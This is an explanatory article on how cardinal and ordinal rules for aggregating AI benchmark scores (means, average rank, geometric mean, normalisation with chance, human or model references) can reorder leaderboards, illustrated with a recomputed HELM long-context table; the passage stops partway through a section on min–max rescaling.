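# Cardinal and Ordinal Scoring in AI Benchmarks: How the Choice Changes Model Rankings

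## Scores, rankings and what a score difference means

A benchmark is a set of test problems and a method for marking the answers. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare AI models. Since no single benchmark covers everything people want from a model, they gather many into a suite, which may hold exam questions in dozens of subjects or a mix of programming, science and office work. Most suites condense the results into a single ranked list of models, called a leaderboard.

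Combining many results into one ranking requires a rule, which can be cardinal or ordinal. Cardinal rules use the size of the gaps between models' scores, while ordinal rules use only the order of the scores. The two kinds of rule can rank different models first on the same results, even when the testing contains no mistakes.

Each test in a suite is a task, and each task has a metric, the formula that converts a model's answers into a number. The most familiar metric is accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. The score matrix is a table of these numbers, with a row for each model and a column for each task. An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns a score matrix into one ranking of the models.

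Each cell of the matrix is usually already an average. *What are the best systems?* (2022), a paper on language-processing benchmarks, describes how practitioners first combine a system's scores on the instances of a task, usually by taking the mean, and then combine the task scores into one figure for the whole benchmark. Most of the argument about cardinal and ordinal scoring concerns the second step.

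### The definitions, and a basic rule of each kind

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) formally defines ordinal and cardinal aggregation rules. Each column of a score matrix orders the models on one task from best to worst, possibly with ties. An aggregation rule is ordinal if it returns the same ranking for any two matrices that cover the same models and tasks and have the same order in every column, even if the scores differ. The rule is cardinal if its ranking differs for at least one such pair.

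The basic cardinal method ranks models by the arithmetic mean of their scores across tasks. Many prominent leaderboards use a version of it. The index described in *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, combines nine evaluations in four categories, with each category weighted at 25%. A snapshot in Sebastian Raschka's model gallery lists Mistral Large 4 at 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for the general category. The mean of the four is 26.05, and the published total is 26.0. Four more points in science would raise that total by one, whether or not the model overtook any rival in that category.

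The basic ordinal rule is the average rank. On each task the best model gets 1, the next gets 2, and so on. Tied models share the places they occupy, so two models tied for second and third get 2.5 each. A model's score is the average of its places over the tasks, and the lowest average ranks first. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026), a computer-vision benchmark, ranks models this way because its metrics have so little in common. One measures how well image regions overlap, another measures image fidelity in decibels, and two measure error, so lower is better. The paper acknowledges that such a ranking can lose nuance when read alone.

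Some rules that look ordinal are cardinal, such as ranking models by their median (middle) score across tasks. If model A scores 40, 60 and 62 on three tasks and model B scores 50, 55 and 70, A leads by 60 to 55. If a more generous marking scheme gave every model 50 more points on the first task, A and B would stay in the same order on every task, but their medians would become 62 and 70, and B would lead. The ranking can change because finding a median requires comparing scores on different tasks, and the order of the models on each task doesn't provide that comparison.

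### What the data contain and what the rule uses

People often run together two separate questions: whether the raw data contain magnitudes at all, and whether the rule makes any use of them.

Zhang and Hardt (2024) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* that HELM, a large suite for language models, compares models by mean win rate, which is how often one model ranks above another. HELM records each model's accuracy, but the win rate ignores how large the differences in accuracy are. HELM's maintainers could switch to average accuracy without running any new tests.

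On LMArena, a public website now called Arena, visitors compare two anonymous answers side by side and vote for the better one. The votes don't record how much better it was. The site feeds them into a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that fits a rating to each model so that differences between ratings predict who wins. These ratings can then be averaged with other scores, which applies a cardinal rule to data that contains only order. Artificial Analysis does this with an Elo rating (the chess version of the same idea) from one of its nine evaluations. According to Raschka, the firm freezes that rating for the official total because the published one can change afterwards.

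Grades fall between cardinal and ordinal scores. Many benchmarks now ask a language model to grade other models' answers, say from 1 to 10. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) note in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* that grades can show that both answers are bad, which a comparison cannot. But they also criticize leaderboards for routinely treating the steps between grades as equal, an error that more data cannot fix.

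Two sets of scores can rank answers in the same order but disagree about which are acceptable. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an AI system drafts five summaries of legal cases. A worker who knows the paralegal's job marks each from 1 to 9, with 7 as the lowest acceptable mark. The worker gives the drafts 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and an AI judge gives them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The orders agree perfectly, but the worker accepts three summaries and the judge accepts none. The paper's data show a similar pattern. It compared 33 judge set-ups with 4,501 workers' ratings. On a measure of agreement with the workers' ordering, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, 25 of the 33 reached at least 0.60. Yet the share of answers the judges found acceptable ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, compared with 61.1% for the workers.

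Whether a judge's fault distorts a ranking by mean score depends on the fault. If one judge marks every model on a task and is uniformly harsh, each model loses the same amount and the ranking stays the same. If the judge grades in too narrow a range, the gaps between models on that task shrink and the task counts for less in the mean than it should.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The standard vocabulary for scores and rankings comes from psychology. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales according to which changes to the numbers preserve their meaning.

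An ordinal scale allows any change that preserves order. The hardness scale for minerals is a classic example, since squaring or cubing its values would leave the minerals in the same order. An interval scale allows only multiplying all the values by a positive constant and adding another constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Equal gaps remain equal, but the zero is a convention, so it makes no sense to call one Celsius temperature twice another. A ratio scale, such as length, allows only the multiplication, as in converting inches to feet.

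A statistic suits a scale if it remains valid under every change the scale permits. The middle item in a list stays in the middle under any order-preserving change, but an item at the mean generally stays there only if the change is linear, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Means therefore require at least an interval scale. Stevens did not want to ban averaging ordinal data, which psychologists did all the time, and he granted that often "it leads to fruitful results". But he warned that such means are in error to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

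Researchers who evaluate search engines disagree about this point. According to *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021), some of the field's best-known metrics for a list of search results are not interval scales, so their scores should not be averaged, yet no experimental paper was known to have stopped averaging them for that reason. *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* (2022) replies that most of these metrics are sound as they stand and largely capture what their designers wanted.

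Accuracy is a ratio scale when it is used to count right answers, since eighty right answers are twice as many as forty. It is a much less reliable scale for measuring how capable a model is. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* that a rise from 98% to 100% does not reflect the same underlying gain as a rise from 50% to 52%. Anyone who averages accuracies to rank models by ability assumes that it does.

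### A ranking that flips while every task keeps its order

To see the effect with two models, suppose model X scores 99% on one task and 50% on another, while model Y scores 97% and 54%. The table gives each result as an accuracy and as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer. The odds are p / (1 − p), where p is the accuracy, so an accuracy of 99% means odds of 99 to 1.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Mean |
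|---|---|---|---|
| X, accuracy | 99% | 50% | 74.5% |
| Y, accuracy | 97% | 54% | 75.5% |
| X, log-odds | 4.60 | 0.00 | 2.30 |
| Y, log-odds | 3.48 | 0.16 | 1.82 |

Model Y leads by one point on mean accuracy, but model X leads comfortably on mean log-odds. The ranking changes because X's two-point lead near the top of the scale becomes 1.12 in log-odds, while Y's four-point lead in the middle becomes 0.16.

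Test theory offers a serious argument for comparing models by log-odds. Test theorists commonly model the chance of a right answer as p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. Solving for θ − b gives ln(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds. When two models answer questions of equal difficulty, b cancels, so the difference in their log-odds equals the difference in their ability. The difference in their accuracy also depends on where the two models are on the curve. Li and colleagues use a version of the formula with extra terms for lucky guesses and for how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones.

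Someone who plans to send both models a hundred questions from each task, and wants the most right answers, should still pick Y, with 151 right answers to X's 149. Someone who reads the scores as evidence of skill, or who cares that Y fails three times as often as X on the first task, has a reason to prefer log-odds. Log-odds also require an adjustment for perfect scores, because the log-odds of 100% are infinite.

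X wins the first task and Y the second under both measures, so each has an average rank of 1.5. Average rank doesn't change with the measure here, but it leaves the models tied, and no ordinal rule that treats the two tasks alike and the two models alike could break the tie.

Switching to ranks does not remove the assumption of equal steps either. An average rank treats the step from first place to second as equal to the step from ninth to tenth, however close or far apart the models are. Stevens made the same point about rank correlation, which people usually consider safe for ordinal data. Average rank is still an ordinal rule, because places depend only on order, but its equal steps are a convention.

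### Why averages across tasks need a common unit

Even if every task had equal steps, averaging across tasks would still require a step on one task to be worth as much as a step on another. Model X beats model Y on the mean if the gaps between them, X's score minus Y's, add up to more than zero over all the tasks. Adding a constant to every model's score on one task leaves the gap unchanged, so the tasks don't need a shared zero. Multiplying every model's score on that task by a constant multiplies the gap by the same amount, which changes the task's weight in the mean, so the tasks need a shared unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* entry states the same condition for sums of people's welfare, where each person's numbers can be shifted separately but any multiplier must be the same for everybody.

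Changing the units of one task can reverse the ranking of X and Y. Y leads when both tasks are scored as fractions, but if the first is written in percent and the second as a fraction, X has 99 and 0.50 against Y's 97 and 0.54. X then leads because the second task barely affects the total. This mistake is easy to spot, but it is harder to catch when the units are unrelated, as in a mean of accuracy, running time and BLEU, a metric that scores a machine translation by how many of its word sequences also occur in a human translation. Accuracy and BLEU are not comparable even though both can run from 0 to 1. A BLEU score of 0.40 can belong to a good translation, while an accuracy of 0.40 on yes-or-no questions is worse than guessing. Running time is measured in seconds and has no such 0-to-1 range.

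The choice of unit can change a ranking. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports HELM results for three older models on a test of formal logic. GPT-4 has an accuracy of 0.65 and takes 0.49 seconds, Qwen1.5 has 0.49 and takes 0.32, and GPT-3.5 has 0.40 and takes 0.41. Since less time is better, one way to combine the two measures is to subtract time from accuracy. With time in seconds, Qwen1.5 ranks first, with 0.17 to GPT-4's 0.16. With time in minutes, GPT-4 ranks first, and with time in milliseconds it ranks last.

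| Unit of time | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | GPT-4 (0.64) | Qwen1.5 (0.48) | GPT-3.5 (0.39) |
| Seconds | Qwen1.5 (0.17) | GPT-4 (0.16) | GPT-3.5 (−0.01) |
| Milliseconds | Qwen1.5 (−319.5) | GPT-3.5 (−409.6) | GPT-4 (−489.4) |

Three units give three rankings. Average rank puts Qwen1.5 first, GPT-4 second and GPT-3.5 third in all of them. (It is no cure-all: add the length of the output, which HELM also records, and the three models tie.)

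A cardinal score can combine accuracy and speed by setting how many seconds a point of accuracy is worth. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) cites DynaScore, a scoring method that sets this rate using the marginal rate of substitution from economics, which is how much of one good people will give up for a little more of another. Any such rate is a judgment about what users want, so testing the models cannot determine it.

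Even when every task is scored by accuracy, an average across tasks may not be meaningful. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, quotes an earlier author's remark that "it is debatable whether error rates in different domains are commensurable", and concludes that if they are not, their averages are meaningless. He makes an exception for closely related problems, such as records of one disease from several hospitals. Zhang and Hardt add that a mean rewards progress on tasks where gains come more easily. Averaging is now the usual way to build a leaderboard, but Demšar found that no more than a tenth of the relevant papers at a leading machine-learning conference averaged over data sets in any year from 1999 to 2003.

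### Tasks as voters, models as candidates

Zhang and Hardt describe a suite as an election in which the tasks are the voters and the models are the candidates. Each column of the score matrix is a ballot. An ordinal rule treats each ballot as a ranking, while a cardinal rule treats it as a set of points and adds them up. This comparison connects benchmarks to social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Its results include Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method of combining rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable demands.

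Economists have long faced a similar problem with units in disputing whether one person's gain in welfare can be measured against another's. Arrow held that it can't, so any order-preserving change to one person's numbers, made separately from everyone else's, loses no information. Ordinal rules treat benchmark tasks the same way, since an order-preserving change to the scores on one task leaves the model ranking unchanged. Utilitarians add up welfare, so they need a common unit across people, just as the arithmetic mean needs one across tasks.

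The analogy between tasks and voters has limits. Unlike citizens, tasks have no claim to an equal say. Nobody picks the citizens, but a benchmark's designer picks every task and can in effect count one twice by including two that are nearly identical. The voters also need not be tasks. *Beyond Arrow*, by Gordienko and colleagues, first treats the metrics as voters on each data set separately, and when those votes are counted by simple majority, a model's speed counts exactly as much as its accuracy.

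## One published results table ranked four ways

Changing the ranking rule can also reorder a complete published leaderboard. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) tested models on very long inputs, ranked them by arithmetic mean and printed every score. Three other common rules, applied to the same scores, produce the same winner, but two of them put a different model second.

The models are old by now. The table is final because HELM stopped adding evaluations to its leaderboards on June 1, 2026, under its *Maintenance Mode Policy*.

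### The tasks and the scores

Mai and Attia used five tasks with 100 test items each. No input was longer than about 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

- **SQuAD** and **HotPotQA** ask questions about short passages hidden among many irrelevant ones. A SQuAD question needs one passage, while a HotPotQA question needs facts from several. The metric checks the reply for the expected answer.
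- **Multiple choice** asks about the plot of an English novel, and the metric is accuracy.
- **Summaries** asks for a summary of a novel's plot. The metric, ROUGE-L, looks for the longest run of words that the summary shares, in the same order but with gaps allowed, with a reference summary.
- **MRCR** hides several identical requests in a long conversation, for instance for a poem about tapirs, and then asks the model to repeat the second poem exactly. The metric measures how closely the reply matches the original text.

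The post's text gives the number of models as ten, but its results table has eleven rows. These are the top five models, with the highest and lowest scores among all eleven on each task.

| Model | SQuAD | HotPotQA | Multiple choice | Summaries | MRCR | Published mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.160 | 0.208 | 0.530 |
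| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.151 | 0.216 | 0.527 |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.146 | 0.256 | 0.525 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.161 | 0.215 | 0.519 |
| Highest of eleven | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.176 | 0.256 | |
| Lowest of eleven | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.110 | 0.099 | |

### Four rules applied to the same scores

Two of the four rules are the arithmetic mean and the average rank. The other two, the geometric mean and min–max rescaling, are cardinal like the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of a model's five scores. Min–max rescaling subtracts the lowest score on a task from each model's score and divides by the gap between the highest and lowest, so the worst model on each task gets 0 and the best gets 1. It then averages each model's rescaled scores across the five tasks.

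GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 4 Maverick change places most dramatically, so they make the best worked example. Places are out of eleven.

| Task | mini: score | mini: place | mini: rescaled | Maverick: score | Maverick: place | Maverick: rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.82 | 3 | 0.813 | 0.78 | 4.5 | 0.688 |
| HotPotQA | 0.64 | 2 | 0.829 | 0.55 | 5.5 | 0.571 |
| Multiple choice | 0.82 | 8.5 | 0.400 | 0.89 | 3 | 0.680 |
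| Summaries | 0.160 | 4 | 0.758 | 0.161 | 3 | 0.773 |
| MRCR | 0.208 | 5 | 0.694 | 0.215 | 3 | 0.739 |
| Average | 0.530 | 4.5 | 0.699 | 0.519 | 3.8 | 0.690 |

For example, rescaling changes mini's 0.82 on SQuAD to (0.82 − 0.56) / (0.88 − 0.56) = 0.813. Mini's scores multiply to 0.01432, so its geometric mean is the fifth root, 0.428. Maverick's scores multiply to 0.01322, so its geometric mean is 0.421.

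The same calculation for all eleven models gives these top fives. (Palmyra's mean comes out at 0.524 instead of the published 0.525 because the printed scores are rounded.)

| Rule | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | GPT-4.1 (0.588) | mini (0.530) | Flash (0.527) | Palmyra (0.524) | Maverick (0.519) |
| Average rank | GPT-4.1 (1.8) | Maverick (3.8) | Flash (4.0) | Palmyra (4.3) | mini (4.5) |
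| Geometric mean | GPT-4.1 (0.467) | Palmyra (0.4286) | mini (0.4278) | Flash (0.4213) | Maverick (0.4209) |
| Mean after rescaling | GPT-4.1 (0.940) | mini (0.699) | Palmyra (0.692) | Maverick (0.690) | Flash (0.689) |

All four rules pick the same top five models, with GPT-4.1 first, but they order the other four differently. Overall measures of agreement barely reflect these differences. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, is about 0.91 between the arithmetic-mean order and the average-rank order of all eleven models. Mai and Attia report a correlation of 0.90 between this leaderboard and HELM Capabilities, a general leaderboard, and call the two rankings similar. They are, but a model can still fall from second to fifth when the correlation is 0.9.

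### Why mini and Maverick trade places

Mini beats Maverick by 0.04 on SQuAD and by 0.09 on HotPotQA. Maverick beats mini by 0.07 on multiple choice, 0.007 on MRCR and 0.001 on summaries. Mini's leads total 0.130 and Maverick's total 0.078, so mini has the higher mean.

Counted in places, mini's two leads are worth 1.5 and 3.5, or 5 in total, and Maverick's three are worth 5.5, 2 and 1, or 8.5 in total. Most of Maverick's total comes from the multiple-choice task. Seven of the eleven models scored between 0.82 and 0.89 there, so trailing Maverick by seven questions in a hundred puts mini in a tie for eighth, while Maverick is third. Scores on HotPotQA are more spread out, so mini's larger lead of nine questions in a hundred gains it fewer places.

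Average rank also hides a difference further down the table. Amazon Nova Premier, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Llama 4 Scout all have an average rank of 6.1, although their means are 0.500, 0.497 and 0.469. Scout ties the other two because it has the best summaries score of all eleven models, which offsets its eighth place on both SQuAD and HotPotQA.

### The summaries column

Scores on the summaries task range only from 0.110 to 0.176, so the gap between the best and worst summariser changes the mean by 0.013, while the same gap on HotPotQA changes it by 0.070. In the average rank, both gaps count equally because first and last are ten places apart on every task.

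Dropping the summaries column leaves the top five in the same order under the arithmetic mean of the other four tasks. Under the average rank, though, Palmyra moves up to second with 3.4, followed by Flash with 3.5, Maverick with 4.0 and mini with 4.6. Maverick loses second place because its third place on summaries was one of its best results, and Palmyra gains because it came eighth on that task.

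The summarisation task may not deserve equal weight in the average rank, because ROUGE-L may not measure much. It rewards shared wording, so a good summary in different words can score badly. Mai and Attia note that HELMET, another benchmark for long inputs, uses model-based metrics to be more reliable. If ROUGE-L is a poor guide to quality here, the average rank gives a noisy ordering a fifth of the weight. But a metric that squeezes good and bad summaries into a narrow band would also produce scores like these. In that case the models may differ a lot as summarisers, and the arithmetic mean almost ignores a skill that the designers meant to test. The range of the scores is consistent with both explanations.

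### Why Palmyra comes second on the geometric mean

With the geometric mean, a 10% higher score helps a model equally on every task, whether the score rises from 0.80 to 0.88 or from 0.20 to 0.22. Differences on the low-scoring tasks therefore matter more than they do with the arithmetic mean.

Palmyra scores 0.256 on MRCR, 23% above mini's 0.208, and is 6% ahead on multiple choice. Those two ratios multiply to 1.306. Mini is ahead by 5% on SQuAD, 12% on HotPotQA and 10% on summaries, and those ratios multiply to 1.294. Palmyra wins because its product is larger, though by less than 1%. In the arithmetic mean, Palmyra's MRCR lead is only 0.048 points, which is smaller than mini's 0.07 lead on HotPotQA.

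Flash and Maverick are even closer, at 0.4213 and 0.4209, and rounding in the published summaries and MRCR scores could reverse their order.

### Why Flash drops to fifth after rescaling

Rescaling stretches each column to the same range, which in effect gives more weight to columns where the models' scores were close together. After rescaling, a gain of 0.01 becomes 0.152 on summaries but only 0.029 on HotPotQA.

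Rescaling hurts Flash. Before rescaling, Flash comfortably beats Maverick overall, leading by 0.07 on SQuAD and 0.001 on MRCR and trailing by 0.02 on multiple choice and 0.010 on summaries. After rescaling, its SQuAD lead becomes 0.219 and its summaries deficit becomes 0.152. Once MRCR and multiple choice are included, Maverick comes out ahead by about 0.006 over the five tasks, or 0.001 in the average. Mini, Palmyra, Maverick and Flash all finish within 0.01 of one another, which is too close for their order to mean much.

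### Small changes that would reorder the table

A 0.002 change in one score would undo Maverick's second place on average rank. If mini had scored 0.162 on summaries instead of 0.160, it would have overtaken Maverick on that task. Maverick's average rank would have slipped to 4.0, level with Flash, and mini's would have improved to 4.3, level with Palmyra. Mini would also have beaten Maverick on pairwise majority, because Maverick leads it on three of the five tasks and summaries is one of them. Mini's arithmetic mean would have risen by 0.0004.

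Small changes can also alter the ranking by arithmetic mean. Each SQuAD, HotPotQA and multiple-choice question is worth 0.01 on its task, and two more right answers from Flash, out of its 300 questions on those three tasks, would have put it ahead of mini. A different sample of 100 questions could easily shift the scores by that much. Changing the order by mean takes a score change comparable to the gap between two models' totals, while a change of any size can affect the average rank if two models were nearly tied on a task.

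The table contains only scores, so it can't establish which of the four rankings is right. That would take outside evidence of how well the models serve people who work with long documents. Someone who wants answers that combine facts from many documents has a reason to prefer mini, which is far ahead of the other three on HotPotQA. Someone who needs to recover exact passages from long conversations has a reason to consider Palmyra. Mai and Attia also acknowledge that the suite leaves out images, realistic conversations and tool use, so even a perfect rule would rank the models on only part of the job.

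### Why GPT-4.1 stays first

GPT-4.1 scores highest on SQuAD, HotPotQA and multiple choice. It is second on summaries, 0.002 behind Llama 4 Scout. Its worst result is fourth place on MRCR, where it trails Flash and Maverick by at most 0.002. No other model beats it on more than one of the five tasks, so it wins every head-to-head comparison by at least four tasks to one.

GPT-4.1 trails substantially only on MRCR, where Palmyra leads it by 0.042. GPT-4.1 leads Palmyra on the other four tasks by a total of 0.358. Palmyra would win on a weighted mean only if MRCR counted for more than eight times as much as each of the other tasks.

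In its post on HELM Capabilities, Stanford CRFM (2025), the research centre behind HELM, ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash first with a mean of 0.679, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.674. It attributes Flash's position mainly to a high score on one task, olympiad-level mathematics problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was best on two of the other four tasks, and two other models were best on one each. Because Flash's lead depends largely on the size of one score, it is more vulnerable to a change of scoring rule than GPT-4.1's.

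### Larger tables and the lowest-score rule

On two other HELM leaderboards, Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, compared the mean with a "weakest-link" rule, which ranks each model by its lowest score on any task. They argue that a mean can hide a serious failure. For example, a model that scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.95 for fluency, 0.88 for coherence and 0.41 for factual accuracy has a mean of 0.79, which looks respectable.

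On HELM Capabilities, with 22 models and five tasks, the top fives under the two rules had four models in common. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from fifth to twelfth because it scored 0.28 on the mathematics problems. On HELM Lite, with 54 models and ten tasks, the top fives had no models in common, and one model moved 21 places. The two HELM Lite rankings still had a correlation of 0.89.

The worry about hidden failures is reasonable, but a lowest-score rule needs comparable scores even more than a mean does. One of the weak scores on HELM Lite is a BLEU score of 0.26 on a translation task, and BLEU is not comparable with accuracy. On the long-context table, all eleven models score lowest on either summaries or MRCR, so the rule would ignore the three question-answering tasks. GPT-4.1 would still come first, with 0.174, but Llama 4 Scout, which is eighth on the mean, would come second, with 0.171.

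### HELM's own change of rule

HELM has used both kinds of rule. In *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) had to combine metrics such as exact match and BLEU. They considered a plain average but called it "dubious semantically", and chose mean win rate, which makes sense even when tasks have different units. They acknowledged the drawback that a model's win rate has no meaning on its own, because it depends on which other models are in the pool.

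By March 2025, Stanford CRFM had dropped mean win rate and ranked the models on HELM Capabilities by mean score, because mean win rate depends on which models are in the pool and because small variations in a task's scores can invert ranks. On the long-context table, a change of 0.002 in mini's summaries score would be enough to do this.

HELM's long-context leaderboard came out six months later and used the mean. Under the old rule, mean win rate, GPT-4.1 would have come first with 0.92, Maverick second with 0.70 and Flash third with 0.68, while mini and Palmyra would have tied for fourth with 0.64. Gordienko and colleagues note that mean win rate gives the same ranking as adding up points for places when no two models tie on any task. Mini and Palmyra tie on win rate but not on average rank because a shared score counts for nothing in win rate and for half a place in average rank.

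The switch brought back the problem of units that Liang and colleagues had wanted to avoid. HELM Capabilities dealt with the most obvious case, a task graded from 1 to 10, by rescaling the grades to run from 0 to 1 before averaging. The five long-context metrics already ran from 0 to 1, so Mai and Attia could average them directly. But the models' scores spanned 0.35 on HotPotQA and only 0.066 on summaries, so HotPotQA has much more influence on the published ranking.

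## Normalisation and averages

Normalisation is the usual remedy when scores spread much more widely on one task than on another, as they did on HELM's long-context table. It rescales each task's scores before anyone averages them, usually with this formula:

normalised score = (score − low) / (high − low)

Here low and high are the task's lower and upper reference scores. A model scores 0 if it matches the lower reference and 1 if it matches the upper one. The formula changes the units and also sets how much each task counts in the average.

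### Choosing references means choosing weights

Subtracting the lower reference leaves the gap between two models unchanged, as adding any constant does, but the division rescales it. Model X's normalised lead over model Y is

(X's score − Y's score) / (high − low)

Normalising a task's scores between a low and a high reference multiplies the task's weight in the mean by 1 / (high − low). A raw point on a task with references of 40 and 60 therefore counts five times as much as a raw point on a task with references of 0 and 100.

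Only the width of a task's reference range affects the ranking by mean normalised score, so references of 0 and 50 produce the same ranking as references of 30 and 80. If every task has a range of the same width, normalising does not change the ranking by mean score.

A designer who averages percentages without normalising them has still chosen a set of weights, because a plain average is the formula's result with references of 0 and 100 on every task.

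### Chance as the lower reference

Random guessing scores about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options and about 10% on one with ten. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, adjusted for this in 2024 when it rebuilt its Open LLM Leaderboard, now archived. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that the new version set each benchmark's lower reference at the score of random guessing and its upper reference at full marks.

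The new leaderboard had six benchmarks. GPQA, a very hard science test, has four options per question, so guessing scores 25 on average. Normalisation therefore shrank its range from 100 points to 75, and each point gained a third in weight. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with ten options, each point gained a ninth. A maths benchmark and an instruction-following benchmark, where guessing earns nothing, kept their old weight. Hugging Face acknowledged that the change effectively reweighted the benchmarks.

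The change can reverse a ranking. In this example, guessing would earn 25 on the first task and 0 on the second.

| | Four-option test | Task with baseline 0 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, raw | 50 | 70 | 60.0 |
| Y, raw | 57 | 62 | 59.5 |
| X, normalised | 33.3 | 70 | 51.7 |
| Y, normalised | 42.7 | 62 | 52.3 |

Y's lead of 7 points on the test grows to 9.3, which outweighs X's lead of 8 on the other task. The ranking depends on the number of answer options. With eight options Y's lead would grow to exactly 8 and the models would tie, and with ten X would stay ahead.

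This baseline makes sense if a model can answer a share k of the questions and guesses the rest at random. Its expected score on a four-option test is then k + (1 − k)/4. Solving for k gives (score − 0.25)/0.75, which is the normalised score. Under this assumption, X can answer a third of the questions and Y can answer 43%. The assumption is rough, because a model that can rule out two wrong options will beat chance without being able to identify the right answer.

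Readers can also mistake normalised scores for percentages of correct answers. Hugging Face reported that Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 4.92 on GPQA, against 19.67 for the version without instruction training. Converted back to raw accuracy, those scores are about 28.7% and 39.8%, so the gap of almost 15 points on the leaderboard was a difference of about 11 questions in a hundred.

Normalisation needs a separate rule for scores below chance. In an example from Hugging Face, model A scores 0 on a task with free-form answers and 52 on a two-option test, while model B scores 10 and 40. The raw means are 26 for A and 25 for B. Hugging Face says that normalising puts B ahead, 5 to almost 0. But the formula turns B's 40 into −20, so B's mean is −5 and A's is 2. B overtakes A only if scores below chance count as 0.

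Counting negative normalised scores as 0 is called clipping, and it raises the average score of models that only guess. On a test with 100 two-option questions, a guessing model's normalised score averages 0, with a standard deviation of 10. Clipping raises that average to about 4.

### Human players and other models as references

Many tasks have no chance score or full marks to use as references. The best-known case is a suite of old Atari video games that researchers use to test reinforcement learning, the training of agents by trial, error and reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025), seven agents scored between 97 and 100 points on Boxing and between 711,000 and 1.08 million on Atlantis, so Boxing would have almost no effect on a raw average.

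The standard solution scales each game's score using human and random scores. *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the formula as (agent − random) / (human − random), where random is the score of an agent that presses buttons at random. A score of 1 means the agent plays as well as the human reference. The weight of each game therefore depends on how far people outscore random play. If people do only slightly better than random on a game, a capable agent can get a normalised score many times higher than 1.

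AI developers use the same formula with other models' scores as the references. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes one such system. For each evaluation, the lower reference is the score of a model that Reflection wants its own model to match or beat, and the upper reference is the score of a stronger model that is the current target. Reflection doesn't clip the normalised scores, so they can fall below 0 or above 1. It averages them within each category, such as safety or instruction-following, and then averages the categories. Reflection compared versions of its model by this final average and tried to raise it during training.

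The weight of each evaluation depends on how far apart two other companies' models score on it. If they score 60 and 62 on one evaluation and 40 and 80 on another, a point on the first counts 20 times as much as a point on the second. If the "stronger" model scores lower on some evaluation, the range is negative, and a candidate's normalised score rises as its raw score falls.

Reflection replaced the upper reference with stronger models as its work went on, and it warns that totals are directly comparable only if they use the same references. A new reference can also change the ranking. Suppose version P leads version Q by 4 points on one evaluation, Q leads P by 3 on another, and the lower and upper references are 50 and 70 on both. P is ahead overall, because 4/20 is more than 3/20. If a new upper reference scores 90 on the first evaluation and 74 on the second, P's lead becomes 4/40,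 or 0.1, and Q's becomes 3/24, or 0.125, so Q is ahead although neither version has changed. Reflection also says that its confidence intervals leave out uncertainty in the references.

*Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026) uses DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score as the lower reference and full marks as the upper one, so a model's result is the share of Flash's remaining gap that it closes. Each point counts double when Flash scores 0.5 and about nine times when Flash scores 0.89. To limit this weight, the benchmark switches to the plain difference in scores once the gap is below 0.10. As a result, if Flash's score on a task rose from 0.89 to 0.91, the weight of a point there would fall from about 9 to 1.

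The same benchmark shows the risk of using a single human reference. One task asks whether momentum exists in tennis. Ten of eleven prize-winning human papers concluded that it does, while the eleventh, which the benchmark had previously used as its only reference, concluded that it doesn't. The benchmark now compares each answer with all eleven papers, so a model gets 0.909 for agreeing with the majority and 0.091 for agreeing with the old reference. According to the benchmark's own paper, even that score reflects which valid statistical test the model chose.

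### The best and worst models in the table

Designers without an outside reference often rescale scores using the lowest and highest values in the score matrix. This min–max rescaling reordered HELM's long-context table. *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) used it to compare ten models on four data-science competitions. One competition used AUC, a measure of how well a model separates two groups, where higher is better. The other three used RMSE, a measure of prediction error, where lower is better. Each model had 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds per attempt. For each competition and time limit, the best model got 1 and the worst got 0.

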